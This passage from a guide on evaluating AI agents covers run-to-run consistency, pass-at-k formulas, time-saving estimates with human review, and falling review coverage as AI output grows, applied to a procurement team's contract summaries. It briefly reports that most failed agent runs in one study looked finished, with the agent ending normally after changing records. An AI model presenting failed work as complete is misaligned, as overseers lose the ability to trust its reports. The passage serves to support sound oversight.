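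A high count of tasks passed at least once is useful only to a team that can tell which attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models, and these often looked finished. In 67% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally after using a tool that changes records, and the last tool response contained no explicit error.

Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated user, who phrased things differently each time, so an agent summarizing a fixed folder of contracts might be more consistent. But other tests also show large differences in consistency. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once and Opus passed 17, but Opus passed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini passed none every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and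 found that results varied on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. The average scores hardly showed this variation because the gains and losses cancelled out.

More capable models aren't necessarily much more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models have come out since, so the team should run its own test.

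Suppose it runs one contract *n* times and the agent passes *c* times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives two formulas for *k* runs drawn from those *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*:

- Chance that at least one passes: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- Chance that all pass: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 7 passes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, the estimated chance that at least one of three runs passes is 1 − 1/120, or about 99%, and the estimated chance that all three pass is 35/120, or about 29%. Both formulas require every run to start fresh, with no files left over from an earlier attempt.

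The ordinary pass rate is the relevant number for a summary that the agent writes once, but for recurring work, the chance that all runs pass matters. If the agent has a 90% chance of getting a monthly spending report right, the chance that all 12 reports in a year are correct is about 28%.

### How much time the process saves

To estimate how much time AI saves, Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional tries the model once, reviews its work and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The average time per task is then

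agent time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × human time.

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete one of GDPval's 220 public tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 produced deliverables about 90 times as fast as people, but with review and rewriting included, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast. With the weaker GPT-4o, it was slower than working without AI.

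In place of an acceptance rate, the paper uses the model's win rate against the human draft, which was 39% for GPT-5. This probably understates the savings, because many losing deliverables are still usable. The procurement team can use its own acceptance rate, say 60%. (It rejects summaries for poor presentation as well as for serious errors, so 40% can fail even though only 20% have a serious error.) With a 30-minute review, each summary takes

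5 + 30 + 0.4 × 180 = 107 minutes,

compared with 180 by hand. With a 90-minute review it takes 167 minutes. The agent has to reach an acceptance rate of 19% to save any time with the shorter review, and 53% with the longer one.

Suppose the shorter review misses 60% of the bad summaries and the longer one misses 25%:

| | 30-minute review | 90-minute review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per summary | 107 minutes | 167 minutes |
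| Time saved compared with 180 minutes | 41% | 7% |
| Bad summaries that reach buyers each month | 24 | 10 |

The longer review takes 200 more hours a month and stops 14 more bad summaries, which is about 14 hours of review for each one. That is worthwhile for large contracts that renew automatically, but not for a $50-a-month contract that the team can cancel at any time.

The formula treats every rejected summary as a complete rewrite. If half of the rejected summaries need only a 10-minute correction, the average falls from 107 to 73 minutes. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the cost per success must include failed attempts, recovery and review. Spending 30 hours a month on testing and maintaining instructions would add 9 minutes to each summary. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, the time needed to review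 human work and the possibility that the human version is poor too.

Asking the agent for a second attempt before a person rewrites the summary can lower or raise the average time. If the second attempt has the same 60% chance of success as the first, the average drops to about 78 minutes. If the agent fails on the same contracts every time, as Claude Opus 5 did on 106 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, the second attempt only adds another round of review, and the average rises to 121 minutes. The team should rerun a few rejected contracts before making second attempts routine.

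### When output grows faster than review

These calculations assume that reviewers keep spending 30 minutes on each summary, which becomes difficult when the agent lets everybody produce more. The most detailed field evidence comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A **pull request** is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it.

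Ten months later, output per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not explain all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold gain. They consider this estimate uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

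| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The pull requests had also become larger, and it seems unlikely that people read twice as many of them just as closely. These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped looking, though, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting.

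If the procurement team's work grew in the same proportions, it would have 620 summaries a month and 150 hours to review them. The team would have to either cut its review time from 30 minutes per summary to about 14.5 or leave about half of the summaries unreviewed.

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. In these figures He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up. The figures are not enough to conclude that the missing review was unnecessary.

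A merge rate measures how often the company accepts changes, so it can stay high because the changes are good or because approval has become easier. The revert rate counts only defects that somebody found and chose to fix by undoing the change. If 5% of changes have a serious defect and developers find and revert 40% of those, the revert rate is 2%. If the defect rate then doubles to 10%, but developers read less of the code and find and revert only 20% of the defective changes, the revert rate is still 2%. The revert rate also excludes problems that appear slowly, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

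In the researchers' model, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. Developers might have been fixing old bugs or new ones, and the data don't distinguish between the two. In a separate check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

Other studies of pull requests are less consistent. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged open-source changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human changes did, although the agents' changes were merged faster on average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined at least 54,000 merged pull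 requests per quarter. The share reviewed by people was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, including changes made without AI.

None of this is direct evidence about contracts, where errors may be even harder to notice than in code. To avoid relying on complaints, the team can keep a record that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for research work. It covers whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, and whether any defect was found during review, after review or once the output was in use. The team should also record the minutes each review took, since a falling average is an early sign that reviewers can't keep up.

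### Widening, holding and withdrawing delegation

The team can now decide how much to delegate by setting limits for each kind of contract. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, adding test runs where mistakes cost more, and keeping the measures separate. If they were combined into one score, a large time saving could hide a rise in escaped defects.

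Suppose the team will tolerate an escaped-defect rate of up to 3% for small contracts it can cancel at any time. A second person can estimate the rate directly by fully rechecking a random sample of released summaries. If 100 summaries are rechecked and none has a serious error, the sampling formula used earlier gives an upper limit of 3.0%. The recheck takes 50 hours, which the team can spread over several months if the agent and the reviewers stay the same.

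| Decision | Conditions | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Widen** | The upper limit is within the team's tolerance, reviewers catch most planted errors, and review time per summary hasn't fallen. | Move one kind of contract from full review to sampling. |
| **Hold** | The sample is too small, the model or skill has just changed, or output is growing faster than review hours. | Keep the current level of review and collect more results. |
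| **Withdraw** | The estimated rate is above the tolerance, a serious error has caused a loss, or the process no longer saves time. | Return to full review or human drafting, and recheck the summaries already released. |

Sampling lets through most of the defects that full review would catch, so before switching from full review to sampling, the team also has to check the agent's own defect rate. If 8% of its summaries of small contracts have serious errors and full review catches three quarters of those, the bad summaries that get through make up 2% of the total. With a 30% sample, reviewers would catch fewer than a quarter of the bad summaries, and those that get through would make up about 6% of the total, twice the tolerance.

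Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, without treating success in one type as evidence about another. A hundred correct summaries of software licences are little evidence that the agent can summarise leases, and no evidence that it should send cancellation notices. Jarmak also recommends always requiring human approval for some actions, however good the agent's record is. For the procurement team, those actions should include every cancellation.

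The team can wait for months of results before delegating more work to the agent, but it must be able to take work back within a day. It can do this only if its staff still have time to do the work themselves. Writing 200 summaries by hand takes 600 hours, so a team that has cut its staff time to 100 hours a month can write only 33 a month. It should decide in advance which 33 contracts to summarize first, starting with the largest and those with the nearest notice deadlines.
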